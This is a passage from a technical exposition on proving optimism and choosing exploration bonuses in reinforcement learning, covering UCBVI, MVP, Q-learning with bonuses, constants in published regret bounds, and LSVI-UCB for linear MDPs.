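This dependence can hurt the learner. If a next state has come up less often than expected, P̂ gives it too little weight. The learner also has less data from that state, so its bonus and V̂ there tend to be larger. Both effects increase (Pₕ − P̂ₕ)V̂ₕ₊₁.

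The usual remedy is to prove the bound for every function that V̂ₕ₊₁ could be. For N fixed functions, applying Hoeffding's inequality to each with failure probability δ/N adds log N to the logarithm in the bonus. If there are S states and values lie between 0 and 1, a finite list is enough because, as Foster and Rakhlin note, the error |(P − P̂)V| is largest at a function that takes only the values 0 and 1. There are 2^S such functions, so log N is proportional to S, and the bonus grows by a factor of order √S.

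With infinitely many states, the list has to come from the form of the estimates. Wang and colleagues' algorithm fits Q̂ₕ by regression, using the reward plus V̂ₕ₊₁ at the observed next state as the target. It recomputes V̂ₕ₊₁ after each episode, so the target for an early transition depends on later episodes. The noise in the targets then no longer has mean zero given the past, so the usual martingale inequality does not apply.

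Wang and colleagues solve this by covering the class of functions the algorithm can produce. The parameters of each function are a vector of d numbers, a d × d matrix and a scale for the bonus, where d is the number of features. They choose a finite list such that every function in the class lies within ε of one on the list. Because the list does not depend on the data, the martingale inequality holds for each function on it. They account separately for the distance from V̂ₕ₊₁ to the nearest listed function. The logarithm of the list's length grows like d², mainly because of the matrix.

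Cai and colleagues thank three researchers for pointing out a problem with the covering number of the value functions in the first version of their paper. They fixed it by adopting a different definition of a linear MDP, in which the same unknown parameters determine PₕV for every function V. This lets the revised algorithm pair each past transition with the value function from its own episode. Because that value function does not depend on the transition, the noise again has mean zero and the proof needs no cover.

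### Bounding the error for V*

The optimal value function is unknown, but it does not depend on the data. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to it directly, without a list of functions. Suppose that (Pₕ − P̂ₕ)Vₕ₊₁* ≤ Γₕ at every state and action. If V̂ₕ₊₁ ≥ Vₕ₊₁*, then

Q̂ₕ = rₕ + P̂ₕV̂ₕ₊₁ + Γₕ ≥ rₕ + P̂ₕVₕ₊₁* + Γₕ ≥ rₕ + PₕVₕ₊₁* = Qₕ*.

Foster and Rakhlin use this induction for UCBVI. It first replaces V̂ with V* while keeping the estimated probabilities P̂, and then replaces P̂ with P.

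For example, suppose an action gives no reward and leads with equal probability to state D, worth 0.5, or state E, worth 0.4, so its true value is 0.45. The learner estimates E correctly but, having little data on D, estimates it at 1. So far, the action has led to D only a quarter of the time. The prediction error is ¼ · (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.025 for V* and ¼ · (1 − 0.4) = 0.15 for V̂. A bonus of 0.05 therefore covers the error for V* but not for V̂. With this bonus, the learner's estimate is ¼ · 1 + ¾ · 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.6, which is above 0.45. Using the true probabilities with V̂ gives 0.7, so ι = 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. A proof that required ι to be non-positive would need a bonus of 0.15 here, three times as large.

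Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Log Gap*, stress that this argument depends on the update being monotone, meaning that a higher V̂ₕ₊₁ never produces a lower Q̂ₕ. They prove V̂ₕ ≥ Vₕ* by induction, using only the best action in each state, so the bonus has to be valid only for that action. But the learner does not know which action is best, so in practice it needs a valid bonus for all of them.

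If the bonus depends only on the number of visits, monotonicity is automatic, because P̂ₕ averages with non-negative weights. It can fail if the bonus depends on how much V̂ₕ₊₁ varies between next states. For example, suppose two equally likely next states have estimates 0 and 1, and the bonus is twice the standard deviation. The mean is 0.5 and the bonus is 1, so their sum is 1.5. Raising the lower estimate to 1 raises the mean to 1 but reduces the bonus to 0, so the sum falls to 1. Designers of such bonuses have to ensure that raising an estimate never lowers the sum.

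Monotonicity can also fail when the learner estimates PₕV̂ₕ₊₁ by regression. A straight line through observations y₀ at x = 0 and y₁ at x = 1 predicts 2y₁ − y₀ at x = 2, so raising y₀ lowers the prediction. With linear features, a higher V̂ₕ₊₁ can lower an estimate in the same way, so the simple argument with V* does not apply.

If the bonus covers the error for V̂, ι is non-positive whether V̂ is a maximum or an average, so this approach works for algorithms that change their policies gradually. A bonus that covers the error in both directions also limits the overestimation, giving −2Γₕ ≤ ιₕ ≤ 0, as Cai and colleagues show. Covering only the error for V* allows a smaller bonus and so less needless exploration, but it requires a greedy learner, because if V̂ averages over the current policy, the induction would compare it with V^π̂, which depends on the data just as V̂ does.

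The argument with V* also leaves part of the work to the regret analysis, which must still bound the overestimation −ιₕ = (P̂ₕ − Pₕ)V̂ₕ₊₁ + Γₕ, and this contains V̂ again. Foster and Rakhlin apply their bound over 2^S functions at this step, so the larger error term appears in their analysis but not in the learner's bonus. Zamir and colleagues instead write V̂ₕ₊₁ as Vₕ₊₁* plus the difference V̂ₕ₊₁ − Vₕ₊₁* and bound the two contributions separately.

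### Clipping

Since each reward is at most 1, no policy can earn more than H − h + 1 from step h on. Optimistic algorithms usually clip their estimates at this level:

Q̂ₕ = min{ rₕ + P̂ₕV̂ₕ₊₁ + Γₕ, H − h + 1 }.

Clipping Q̂ₕ at H − h + 1 cannot lower it below Qₕ*, because Qₕ* is itself at most H − h + 1. Clipping also keeps ιₕ non-positive. Since V̂ₕ₊₁ is clipped at H − h, rₕ + PₕV̂ₕ₊₁ is at most 1 + (H − h). Wherever clipping takes effect at step h, Q̂ₕ equals that same bound, so ιₕ is at most zero. Clipping cannot increase the overestimation, because it only lowers Q̂ₕ.

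The argument that ι ≤ 0 requires the ceiling on the estimates to rise by at least the largest possible reward with each step back from the end of the episode. Foster and Rakhlin scale the rewards so that the total over an episode is at most 1, and they clip every estimate at 1. An action with reward 0.5 that leads to a state with estimated value 1 then has Q̂ = 1, although rₕ + PₕV̂ₕ₊₁ = 1.5, so ι = 0.5. Q̂ is still at least Q*, because Q* is at most 1 in this scaling. That is enough for their proof, but a proof that relied on ι ≤ 0 would fail.

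### Where the regret proof uses optimism

Foster and Rakhlin bound a greedy learner's loss by −Σₕ E_π̂[ιₕ], assuming that Q̂ ≥ Q* everywhere. They then remark that the proof uses a much weaker condition. As in the decomposition by Osband and colleagues, it needs optimism only to show that V₁* − V̂₁ ≤ 0 in the episode's starting state.

Suppose the learner estimates B at 0.7 instead of 1 and C at 0.8 instead of 0.2, with no error at the start. Its estimate for R is then 0.75, above the true value of 0.6, even though it underestimates B by 0.3. The bound on its loss is the expected overestimation on its path, ½ · (−0.3) + ½ · 0.6 = 0.15. Its actual loss is zero because it takes R.

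UCBVI nevertheless makes its estimates optimistic at every step because it uses backward induction to obtain an optimistic estimate at the start. The learner cannot determine in advance that an overestimate at C will offset an underestimate at B. Some algorithms aim for optimism only at the start, using methods other than a bonus for each state and action.

### Discounted rewards

Many problems have no last step. In these problems, the learner multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If rewards are at most 1, no value exceeds 1/(1−γ). The Bellman equation becomes Q* = r + γPV*, which is the same at every step, and the induction has no final step to start from.

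If Q̂ is bounded and satisfies Q̂ ≥ r + γPV̂ with V̂ = maxₐ Q̂, then Q̂ ≥ Q* follows without induction. Let m be the largest amount by which V* exceeds V̂ in any state. For every state and action, Q* − Q̂ is at most γP(V* − V̂), and hence at most γm. Applying this bound to the action that maximizes Q* gives V* − V̂ ≤ γm in every state, so m ≤ γm. Since γ is less than 1, m cannot be positive, so Q* − Q̂ ≤ γm ≤ 0.

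In practice, a learner stops after a finite number of updates, and each new Q̂ uses the V̂ from the previous update. The induction can then run over updates instead of steps. The learner starts with Q̂ = 1/(1−γ) everywhere, which is certainly at least Q*, and repeats

Q̂ ← min{ r + γP̂V̂ + Γ, 1/(1−γ) }.

If the bonus is valid for V*, each update turns one upper bound into another by the same argument as before. The learner can therefore stop at any time and still have an upper bound, though stopping early leaves the estimates higher than necessary. If Γ depends only on visit counts, the effect of the starting value is multiplied by γ with each update. For γ = 0.9, the starting value is 10, and after 44 updates it contributes less than 0.1.

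If the starting value is too low, the estimates can stay below Q* even when every update is exact. In a process with one state, one action and a reward of 1 at every step, Q* is 10 for γ = 0.9. A learner that knows this process exactly but starts from zero gets estimates of 1, 1.9 and 2.71 from its first three updates, and its later estimates never reach 10.

Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, do start from zero, with one update per episode. They also allow an adversary to change the rewards between episodes, so there is no fixed Q* to bound. Their proof uses a two-sided inequality instead. Leaving aside a modification of the process described below, it reads

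r + γPV̂ᵏ ≤ Q̂ᵏ⁺¹ ≤ r + γPV̂ᵏ + 2Γ,

where k counts episodes. It follows from a bonus that covers the error |(P − P̂)V̂ᵏ|, so this is the approach that bounds the error for V̂.

Both sides contain V̂ᵏ, but a regret formula for a single estimate would need V̂ᵏ⁺¹, so the proof has to account for the change V̂ᵏ⁺¹ − V̂ᵏ. Moulin and colleagues group the episodes into epochs, during which the bonuses stay fixed. On the best policy's path, the changes within an epoch sum to the last value minus the first. Each epoch therefore adds at most twice the largest possible estimate to the regret bound, and a new epoch begins only when the data have reduced the uncertainty substantially. On the learner's path, the proof relies on the policy changing only gradually from one episode to the next.

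Moulin and colleagues also replace clipping. They add an imaginary state that pays the maximum reward Rₘₐₓ forever and is therefore worth Rₘₐₓ/(1−γ). The learner plans as if each action led there with a probability p that rises with the bonus:

Q̂ᵏ⁺¹ = (1−p)·(r + Γ + γP̂V̂ᵏ) + p·Rₘₐₓ/(1−γ).

If γ = 0.9 and Rₘₐₓ = 1, the imaginary state is worth 10. For an action with r = 0.5 and γP̂V̂ᵏ = 4, a bonus of 20 and p = 0.99 give an estimate of about 10.1, compared with 24.5 without the imaginary state. With a bonus of 0.1 and p = 0.001, the estimate is about 4.6, almost the same as without the imaginary state.

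The two-sided inequality holds exactly in this modified process, with its own rewards and transition probabilities and the bonus scaled by 1−p. Every policy has at least as high a value there as in the real process, so the modification is itself optimistic. It also keeps the policy simple, because a vector of d numbers and a d × d matrix are enough to compute it. With clipped estimates, a learner that changes its policy gradually would have to store all its past parameters and bonuses.

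## Choosing the bonus when states can be counted

Both ways of proving optimism require a bonus at least as large as a prediction error, either for V̂ or for V*. When there are few enough states and actions to list, the learner can count how often it has tried each action in each state and compute the bonus from that count. With all the usual formulas, the bonus shrinks as the count n grows, but even in a small problem, two formulas can give bonuses that differ by a factor of more than 40 after the same number of visits.

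### UCBVI step by step

*Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) introduces UCBVI, which keeps a table of transition counts. Before each episode, the learner recomputes the transition frequencies P̂ from the table and plans backwards as described earlier. An action it has never tried in a state gets the value H. For every other action, Q̂ₕ is the smallest of rₕ + P̂V̂ₕ₊₁ + Γₕ, the cap H and the previous episode's Q̂ₕ. The learner then plays the episode greedily and adds the observed transitions to the table.

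Taking the minimum with the previous episode's Q̂ₕ preserves optimism, because the smallest of several upper bounds is still an upper bound. It also ensures that the estimates never rise from one episode to the next. So if Q̂ₕ keeps its old value, rₕ + PₕV̂ₕ₊₁ cannot have risen since that value was set, and if ι was non-positive then, it remains so.

Azar and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities are the same at every step, so the learner can pool its visits from all steps. If the probabilities differ between steps, the learner needs separate counts for each step, as in the version by Chen and colleagues, and must learn H times as many probabilities. Planning takes about as much computation per episode as solving a known Markov decision process.

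### The Hoeffding bonus

Consider one state, action and step. Imagine that the environment draws a long list of next states for them before learning starts, and hands out the next entry at each visit. Whatever the learner does, the first n entries are independent draws from Pₕ. The function Vₕ₊₁* does not depend on them and lies between 0 and H, so Hoeffding's inequality gives

Pr( |(P̂ₕ − Pₕ)Vₕ₊₁*| > x ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nx²/H²).

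Setting the right side equal to a failure probability δ′ and solving for x yields the bonus

Γ = H·√( log(2/δ′) / (2n) ).

The learner needs one such bound for every state, action and step, and for every possible number of visits from 1 to K, because the number of visits by a given episode depends on what the learner has seen. There are SAHK bounds in all, so setting δ′ = δ/(SAHK) keeps the total failure probability at most δ. With 5 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and 500 episodes, there are 50,000 bounds, and δ′ = 10⁻⁶ keeps the total failure probability at most 5 per cent. Since δ′ appears only inside a logarithm, ten times as many episodes would raise the bonus by only about 8 per cent.

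For H = 10 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the bonus is 2.69 after 100 visits and 0.27 after 10,000. For the first seven visits it exceeds 10, so clipping holds the estimate at the cap. The bonuses also add up, because V̂ₕ₊₁ already contains those of all later steps. If the learner has tried everything 100 times, the bonuses alone push every estimate in the first six steps up to the cap of 10, and the learner cannot yet tell good actions from bad ones there. After 10,000 visits to everything, they add only about 2.4 to an estimate at the first step. (With known rewards, the last step needs no bonus.)

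### The cost of covering every value function

If the bonus has to cover the error for V̂, accounting for all 2^S functions listed in the previous section replaces log(2/δ′) with log(2/δ′) + S·log 2, which explains the extra factor of order √S. For δ′ = 10⁻⁶ and 20 states, the logarithmic term rises from 14.5 to 28.4 and the bonus grows by a factor of 1.4. For 1,000 states, the term is about 708 and the bonus is 7 times as large as it would be without S·log 2, so the learner needs 49 times as many visits to reduce it to the same level.

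UCRL2 has a similarly loose regret bound because it uses confidence regions for the transition probabilities themselves. Azar and colleagues instead bound the error in the Q-value, which is a single number for each state and action, whereas there are S transition probabilities. This lowers the regret bound from order HS√(AT) to order H√(SAT) for large T, ignoring logarithms, where T = HK is the total number of steps.

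Khodadadian and Moharrami (2025), in *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning*, accept the term in S and make the bonus larger still. In the notation used here, their bonus is

Γₕ = (H−h)·√( (½·S·log 2 + μK^α) / n ),

with μ > 0 and α between 0 and 1. The factor H−h replaces H because no policy can earn more than that after step h. The term μK^α amounts to a failure probability of about exp(−2μK^α) per bound, far smaller than usual. With μ = 1, α = ½ and 10,000 episodes, it is e⁻²⁰⁰. The aim is to make very large regret extremely unlikely, where the usual analysis only limits the regret with, say, 95 per cent probability. In exchange the learner explores more, and the bound on its expected regret grows in proportion to S + K^α.

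### Using the variance

Hoeffding's bonus can also be written as √(2·(H²/4)·log(2/δ′)/n). H²/4 is the largest variance that a quantity between 0 and H can have, so the bonus treats next-step values as if they always varied that much. Bernstein's inequality uses the actual variance. The "empirical" version of it, which Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, quote among their tools, uses the variance in the sample and limits the error to

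√( 2·Var·log(2/δ′) / (n−1) ) + 7H·log(2/δ′) / (3(n−1)).

Suppose next-step values have a standard deviation of 1, again with H = 10 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶. After 10,000 visits, the two terms are 0.054 and 0.034, and their sum is a third of the Hoeffding bonus. After 100 visits, they are 0.54 and 3.42, and their sum is larger than the Hoeffding bonus of 2.69. The sum is smaller than the Hoeffding bonus only with enough data, because the second term shrinks like 1/n and is large when n is small.

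The reduction in regret comes from a limit on how much the next-step values can vary over a whole episode. Under a fixed policy π, the quantity rₕ + Vₕ₊₁^π(sₕ₊₁) − Vₕ^π(sₕ) measures how much better or worse than expected the transition at step h was. Given the past, it has mean zero and the same variance as the next-step value. These quantities sum over the episode to the total reward minus its expectation. Since they are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the total reward, which is at most H²/4.

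For H = 10, the variances therefore sum to at most 25 over an episode, whereas the Hoeffding bonus allows for 25 at every step. The randomness may be concentrated in one early step or spread across all ten, but the variance cannot reach its maximum at every step. On average, the variance per step is lower than the Hoeffding bonus allows for by a factor of H, and the standard deviation by √H. Summed over all episodes, the smaller bonuses reduce the regret bound from order H√(SAT) to √(HSAT), which matches the known lower bound for large T up to logarithms.

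### When a higher estimate lowers the update

V* is unknown, so the learner uses the variance of V̂ under P̂. Raising V̂ can then lower the update. In the earlier example with two equally likely next states, raising the estimates from 0 and 1 to 1 and 1 lowered the update from 1.5 to 1.0.

An overestimate at one step can thus cause an underestimate at the step before. Suppose an action with no reward leads to states worth 0 and 1 with probability 0.45 each, and to a third state worth 10 with probability 0.1. Its true value is 1.45. In four visits, the learner has reached each of the first two states twice and never reached the third. With exact estimates of all three states and a bonus of 4√(variance/n), the update gives 1.5, which is above the true value. But if the learner overestimates the first state at 1, the bonus falls to 0 and the update gives 1.0, which is too low even though none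 of the next-step estimates is.

Azar and colleagues deal with this by adding a third term to the bonus, large enough to make up for any shortfall in the variance of V̂ compared with that of V*:

√( (8/n) · Σ over s′ of P̂(s′|s,a) · min{ 100²·H³S²A·L²/n′(s′), H² } ),

where n′(s′) is the number of visits to s′ at the next step and L = log(5SAT/δ). In theory this term becomes negligible as the learner gets to know the next states. With 5 states, 2 actions, 10 steps, 100,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, however, n′ would have to exceed two billion before the minimum fell below H². Throughout such a run the third term equals H√(8/n), which is about as large as a Hoeffding bonus.

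### How MVP restores monotonicity

*Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* introduced an algorithm called Monotonic Value Propagation, or MVP, whose bonus needs no third term. In the version by Chen and colleagues, it is

Γ = c₁·√( Var·log(1/δ′)/n ) + c₂·H·log(1/δ′)/n, with c₁ ≥ 4 and c₂ ≥ c₁².

The second term is large enough to prevent the drop. The proof uses the fact that Γ, as a sum of non-negative terms, is at least the larger of c₁√(Var·log(1/δ′)/n) and c₁²H·log(1/δ′)/n. Let f(V) be P̂V plus this maximum, with the variance computed for V. Then f never decreases when the value V(s′) of any next state increases.

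If the count term c₁²H·log(1/δ′)/n is the larger, only the mean changes, and f rises at the rate P̂(s′). If the variance term is the larger, f changes at the rate

P̂(s′) · [ 1 − c₁·(P̂V − V(s′))·√( log(1/δ′)/(n·Var) ) ].

The variance term is larger only if the square root in this expression is at most 1/(c₁H). Since P̂V − V(s′) is at most H, the bracket is then at least zero.

Optimism then follows by backward induction. Wherever clipping has no effect and V̂ₕ₊₁ ≥ Vₕ₊₁*,

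Q̂ₕ ≥ rₕ + f(V̂ₕ₊₁) ≥ rₕ + f(Vₕ₊₁*) ≥ rₕ + PₕVₕ₊₁* = Qₕ*.

The last inequality determines the constants. The maximum of two terms is at least half their sum, so with c₁ = 4 the maximum is at least 2√(Var·log(1/δ′)/n) + 8H·log(1/δ′)/n. For n > 2, the empirical Bernstein inequality requires the same first term, but a coefficient of only 14/3 instead of 8 in the second. For n ≤ 2, the bonus exceeds the cap anyway.

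In the three-state example, with H = 10 and log(1/δ′) taken as 1, the count term is 16·10/4 = 40, so the estimate is at the cap whatever the variance. In general, the variance term can exceed the count term only after 64·log(1/δ′) visits, or 884 for δ′ = 10⁻⁶. Monotonicity therefore leads to more exploration early on.

Chen and colleagues' version of MVP also recomputes P̂ for a state and action only when their count reaches a power of two, using only the visits since the last update. In a million episodes, P̂ changes about 20 times for each state, action and step, while UCBVI may change it a million times. With so few possible update histories, the proof can take a union bound over all of them without loosening the regret bound much. The regret is then of order √(SAH³K), up to logarithmic factors, whenever this is below the trivial bound HK. This rate is the best possible when transition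 probabilities differ between steps.

Existing proofs guarantee UCBVI the same rate only after about S³AH³ episodes, which is 250,000 for 5 states, 2 actions and 10 steps. Chen and colleagues write that nobody knows whether UCBVI needs this initial phase or the proofs are too loose. They call MVP the only online algorithm known not to need one.

### Monotonicity up to a factor of 100

The induction also works under a condition weaker than strict monotonicity, which Zhou and colleagues use in a setting where episodes may be extremely long. They assume that the total reward in an episode is at most 1 and that the transition probabilities are the same at every step. They prove a regret bound of order √(SAK) + S⁸A³, up to logarithms in S, A, K and 1/δ. The bound does not depend on the episode length H.

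A union bound over the H functions V₁*, …, V_H* would add log H to the logarithm in the bonus, and covering all functions would add a term in S. To avoid both, the proof uses the fact that Vₕ* never increases with h, since fewer steps remain. If we round every value down to a multiple of ε, each change from one step to the next lowers at least one of the S rounded values by at least ε. The sequence therefore contains at most 1 + S/ε different rounded functions. With 200 states and ε = 0.01, this limit is 20,001 for any episode length.

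Rounding can increase the variance, however. With ε = 0.01, values of 0.0199 and 0.0201 become 0.01 and 0.02, and if they are equally likely, their variance rises 2,500-fold. Zhou and colleagues therefore round only values more than 2ε from the mean and bound the contribution of the others separately. A tiny increase in V̂ can then move a value across the 2ε threshold and make the bonus jump, so the update is no longer monotone.

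They require two properties of a basic bonus b, which depends on V:

P̂V* + b(V*) ≥ PV*, and P̂V + 100·b(V) ≥ P̂V′ + b(V′) whenever V ≥ V′.

The learner adds 100·b instead of b. If V̂ₕ₊₁ ≥ Vₕ₊₁*, then

Q̂ₕ = r + P̂V̂ₕ₊₁ + 100·b(V̂ₕ₊₁) ≥ r + P̂Vₕ₊₁* + b(Vₕ₊₁*) ≥ r + PVₕ₊₁* = Qₕ*.

A bonus with only the variance term would still fail. In the two-state example, that term is zero when both estimates are 1, and multiplying it by 100 leaves it at zero. With a minimum bonus of 0.01, the update for these estimates would be 1 + 100·0.01 = 2, which exceeds the 1.5 for estimates of 0 and 1.

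The factor of 100 does not change how regret grows with K. But if b shrinks like 1/√n, the learner needs 10,000 times as many visits to bring 100·b down to the level of b. The formal theorem also assumes at least 200 states and 8 actions, for which S⁸A³ exceeds 10²¹. A learner can lose at most 1 per episode in this setting, so the bound is informative only after more than 10²¹ episodes. The bound is interesting for its rate, which matches that of a one-step problem with S separate situations.

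### Q-learning with a bonus

The algorithms so far store an estimate of every transition probability. Q-learning stores only the Q-values and adjusts one of them after each step. For 1,000 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, this means 100,000 numbers instead of 100 million. In 2018, Jin and co-authors added a bonus to it and proved a regret bound, which Chen and colleagues reproduce. All Q̂-values start at H. On the n-th visit to a state and action at step h, with next state s′, the learner sets

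Q̂ₕ(s,a) ← (1−ηₙ)·Q̂ₕ(s,a) + ηₙ·[ rₕ(s,a) + V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) + Γₙ ],

where ηₙ = (H+1)/(H+n) and Γₙ = c·√( H³·log(SAT/δ)/n ) for a sufficiently large constant c. V̂ₕ is the largest Q̂ₕ in the state, clipped at H.

The step size η₁ is 1, so the first visit erases the starting value. After N visits, Q̂ is a weighted average of the N bracketed targets, in which the target from visit n has weight

wₙ = ηₙ·(1−ηₙ₊₁)·(1−ηₙ₊₂)···(1−η_N).

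For H = 10 and N = 100, the latest target has weight 0.1, ten times its share in a plain average. The last 10 targets have 67 per cent of the weight, and the first 50 have less than 0.1 per cent. The old targets should get little weight because they contain early values of V̂ₕ₊₁, which were mostly bonus.

The step size also limits how much errors grow. The weights that a single target receives in all later estimates sum to exactly 1 + 1/H, so an error in V̂ₕ₊₁ grows by at most this factor when it passes to step h, and by at most (1+1/H)^H < e over the whole episode. In a plain average, a target has weight 1/N after N visits, so the weights of an early target sum to roughly log K. A factor of that size at every step would make the regret bound exponential in H.

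Favouring recent targets also makes the average noisier, because it effectively uses less data. With H = 10, the weighted average after 100 visits reduces noise only about as much as an equally weighted average of 18 visits would. This is why the bonus contains H³ where Hoeffding's contains H²/2. Even with c = 1 and the same logarithm, the bonus is √(2H) times as large as Hoeffding's, or about 4.5 times for H = 10.

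The proof of optimism works without P̂. Let i number the earlier visits to the same state and action, sᵢ′ be the next state on visit i, and V̂ⁱ be the estimate of Vₕ₊₁* at that time. After at least one visit, subtracting Qₕ* = rₕ + PₕVₕ₊₁* from the weighted average gives

Q̂ₕ − Qₕ* = Σᵢ wᵢ·[ (V̂ⁱ − Vₕ₊₁*)(sᵢ′) + (Vₕ₊₁*(sᵢ′) − PₕVₕ₊₁*) + Γᵢ ].

By the induction hypothesis, the estimates were optimistic in earlier episodes, so the difference V̂ⁱ − Vₕ₊₁* is non-negative. The term Vₕ₊₁*(sᵢ′) − PₕVₕ₊₁* is noise with mean zero. The squares of the weights sum to at most 2H/N, so by the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality the weighted noise is at most of order √(H³·log(SAT/δ)/N). The weighted bonuses sum to at least c√(H³·log(SAT/δ)/N), because earlier bonuses were larger than the current one. A large enough c makes the whole sum non-negative.

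This argument relies on V* and does not determine the sign of ι, because Q̂ₕ is built from old values of V̂ₕ₊₁, whereas ι is defined using the current one.

The regret of Q-learning is of order √(SAH⁵K), and a Bernstein bonus lowers it to √(SAH⁴K) for large K. Later versions also reduce the variance of the targets and reach √(SAH³K), but only after an initial phase. No version of Q-learning yet matches MVP's guarantee for every number of episodes.

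### Constants and experiments

These rates leave out constants, which matter in any run of realistic length. In *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025) tighten the bonuses without otherwise changing the algorithm. With L = log(5HSAT/δ), their Hoeffding bonus is 2HL/√n, compared with 7HL/√n and a slightly smaller L in Azar and colleagues' version. In the Bernstein bonus, they reduce the factor 8 under both square roots to 4, the 14/3 in the count term to 7/3, and the 100² to 84².

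The table gives the sizes of several bonuses for 5 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and 100,000 episodes, with δ = 0.05 and a standard deviation of 1 for next-step values. The first row is the bonus derived above, with a union bound that allows for pooled visits.

| Bonus | After 1,000 visits | After 100,000 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, as derived above | 1.05 | 0.11 |
| Hoeffding, Azar and colleagues | 45.9 | 4.59 |
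| Hoeffding, Drago and colleagues | 14.6 | 1.46 |
| Bernstein, Azar and colleagues | 2.27 | 0.14 |
| Bernstein, Drago and colleagues | 1.47 | 0.10 |
| MVP form with c₁ = 4, c₂ = 16, Chen and colleagues | 7.17 | 0.14 |

The two published Hoeffding bonuses are much larger than Hoeffding's inequality requires, mainly because L is outside the square root. Both published Bernstein bonuses are close to the plain Hoeffding bonus even after 100,000 visits, because the third term dominates them.

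With the new bonuses, Drago and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, the regret is at most

10e·HL√(SAT) + (8/3)e·H²S²AL²

for the Hoeffding version and

24e·L√(HSAT) + 616e·H²S²AL² + 4e·√(H²TL)

for the Bernstein version. The leading constants of Azar and colleagues are 20 and 30, but Drago and colleagues believe that the original bounds lack a factor of e. With that factor restored, the leading terms improve by factors of 2 and 1.25. (Their own summary lists a factor of 10 for the Hoeffding version, which does not follow from the two theorems.)

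The first experiment used randomly generated processes with 3 states, 3 actions and 5 or 10 steps, and ran each algorithm ten times for 100,000 and for a million episodes. UCBVI with either Bernstein bonus had far lower regret than MVP or UCBVI with the original Hoeffding bonus. The regret of the latter two began to level off only in the million-episode runs. The second experiment used RiverSwim, a standard exploration test in which a swimmer must keep swimming against a current to reach the best reward. With 5 states and 10 steps, the original Bernstein bonus led to 1.87 times as much regret as the tighter one, averaged over four runs. MVP's regret was still growing in proportion to the number of episodes when the runs ended.

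These results reflect the constants more than the difference between the two inequalities. For δ = 0.05, in the million-episode runs with 10 steps per episode, the original Hoeffding bonus stays above the cap until the learner has tried an action in a state about 25,700 times. The plain Hoeffding bonus, which Drago and colleagues did not test, would fall below the cap after about a dozen tries.

The regret bounds do not explain the ranking either. For the same runs, the new bounds are about 78 million for the Hoeffding version and 2.9 billion for the Bernstein version. Both exceed 10 million, the most any learner can lose in a million episodes of 10 steps. The Hoeffding version has the smaller bound at this scale, but it did far worse in the experiments.

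## Choosing the bonus with linear features

Visit counts are of little use when the learner rarely sees the same state twice. If the state is a camera image or a set of joint angles, nearly every count is zero and nearly every estimate stays at the cap. The learner therefore has to generalize from the states it has visited to similar ones. A common approach is to describe each state-action pair by d numbers, called features, and assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them. The bonus then depends on how much data the learner has on similar features, and the regret bound depends on d instead of the numbers of states and actions.

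### Linear MDPs

Write φ(s,a) for the vector of features. A decision process is a linear MDP if, at every step h,

rₕ(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀθₕ and Pₕ(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀμₕ(s′).

The learner knows φ but not the vector θₕ or the vectors μₕ(s′), one for each possible next state s′. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) scales the features so that φ(s,a) has length at most 1.

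The definition is easiest to picture when the features are non-negative and sum to 1, because each feature can then represent one probability distribution over next states. An action with features (0.3, 0.7) draws its next state from the first distribution with probability 0.3 and from the second with probability 0.7. A finite process with S states and A actions is also a linear MDP, with one feature for each state-action pair, so d = SA.

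For any function V of the next state, linearity gives

rₕ(s,a) + (PₕV)(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀ[ θₕ + Σ over s′ of μₕ(s′)·V(s′) ].

The bracket is a vector of d numbers that does not depend on s or a. With a policy's value function in the bracket, the policy's Q-function is linear in the features, and the same holds for Q*. With the learner's estimate V̂ₕ₊₁ there instead, rₕ + PₕV̂ₕ₊₁ is also linear, however irregular V̂ₕ₊₁ is, so a linear regression can fit it without systematic error.

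With infinitely many states there are infinitely many vectors μₕ(s′), and no finite amount of data determines them all. But the learner needs only the d numbers in the bracket for each value function it uses.

### LSVI-UCB and the width of an estimate

Jin and colleagues' algorithm, LSVI-UCB (least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds), plans backwards from step H before each episode, as UCBVI does. It replaces the average over past visits with a linear fit to all past transitions at step h. Let i number the earlier episodes, and let φᵢ, rᵢ and sᵢ′ be the features, reward and next state that the learner met at step h in episode i. The learner chooses the weights w that minimise

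Σᵢ [ rᵢ + V̂ₕ₊₁(sᵢ′) − φᵢᵀw ]² + λ·|w|².

This is ridge regression: least squares with a penalty on large weights, which keeps the solution unique when data are scarce. Jin and colleagues set λ to 1. With Λ = λI + Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, the solution and the resulting estimate are

ŵ = Λ⁻¹ Σᵢ φᵢ·[ rᵢ + V̂ₕ₊₁(sᵢ′) ],

Q̂ₕ(s,a) = min{ φᵀŵ + β·√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), H }, with φ = φ(s,a).

The bonus is a constant β times √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), the width at φ. If each state-action pair has its own feature, Λ is diagonal with entries n + λ, where n is the number of times the learner has tried that pair. The width is then 1/√(n + λ), which is similar to the count-based bonuses. In general, one over the squared width is the effective number of times the learner has tried φ.

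Two features are enough to show how the width behaves. The table gives it for λ = 1 and two sets of past data.

| Past data | Width at (1, 0) | Width at (0, 1) | Width at (½, ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 tries of (1, 0) and 3 of (0, 1) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 98 tries of (½, ½) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

In the first row, the learner has never taken an action with features (½, ½), yet the width there is the same as if it had taken one about 15 times. In the second row, the data give a good estimate of the sum of the two weights but almost no information about their difference, so the width at (1, 0) is still 0.71, compared with 1 before any data.

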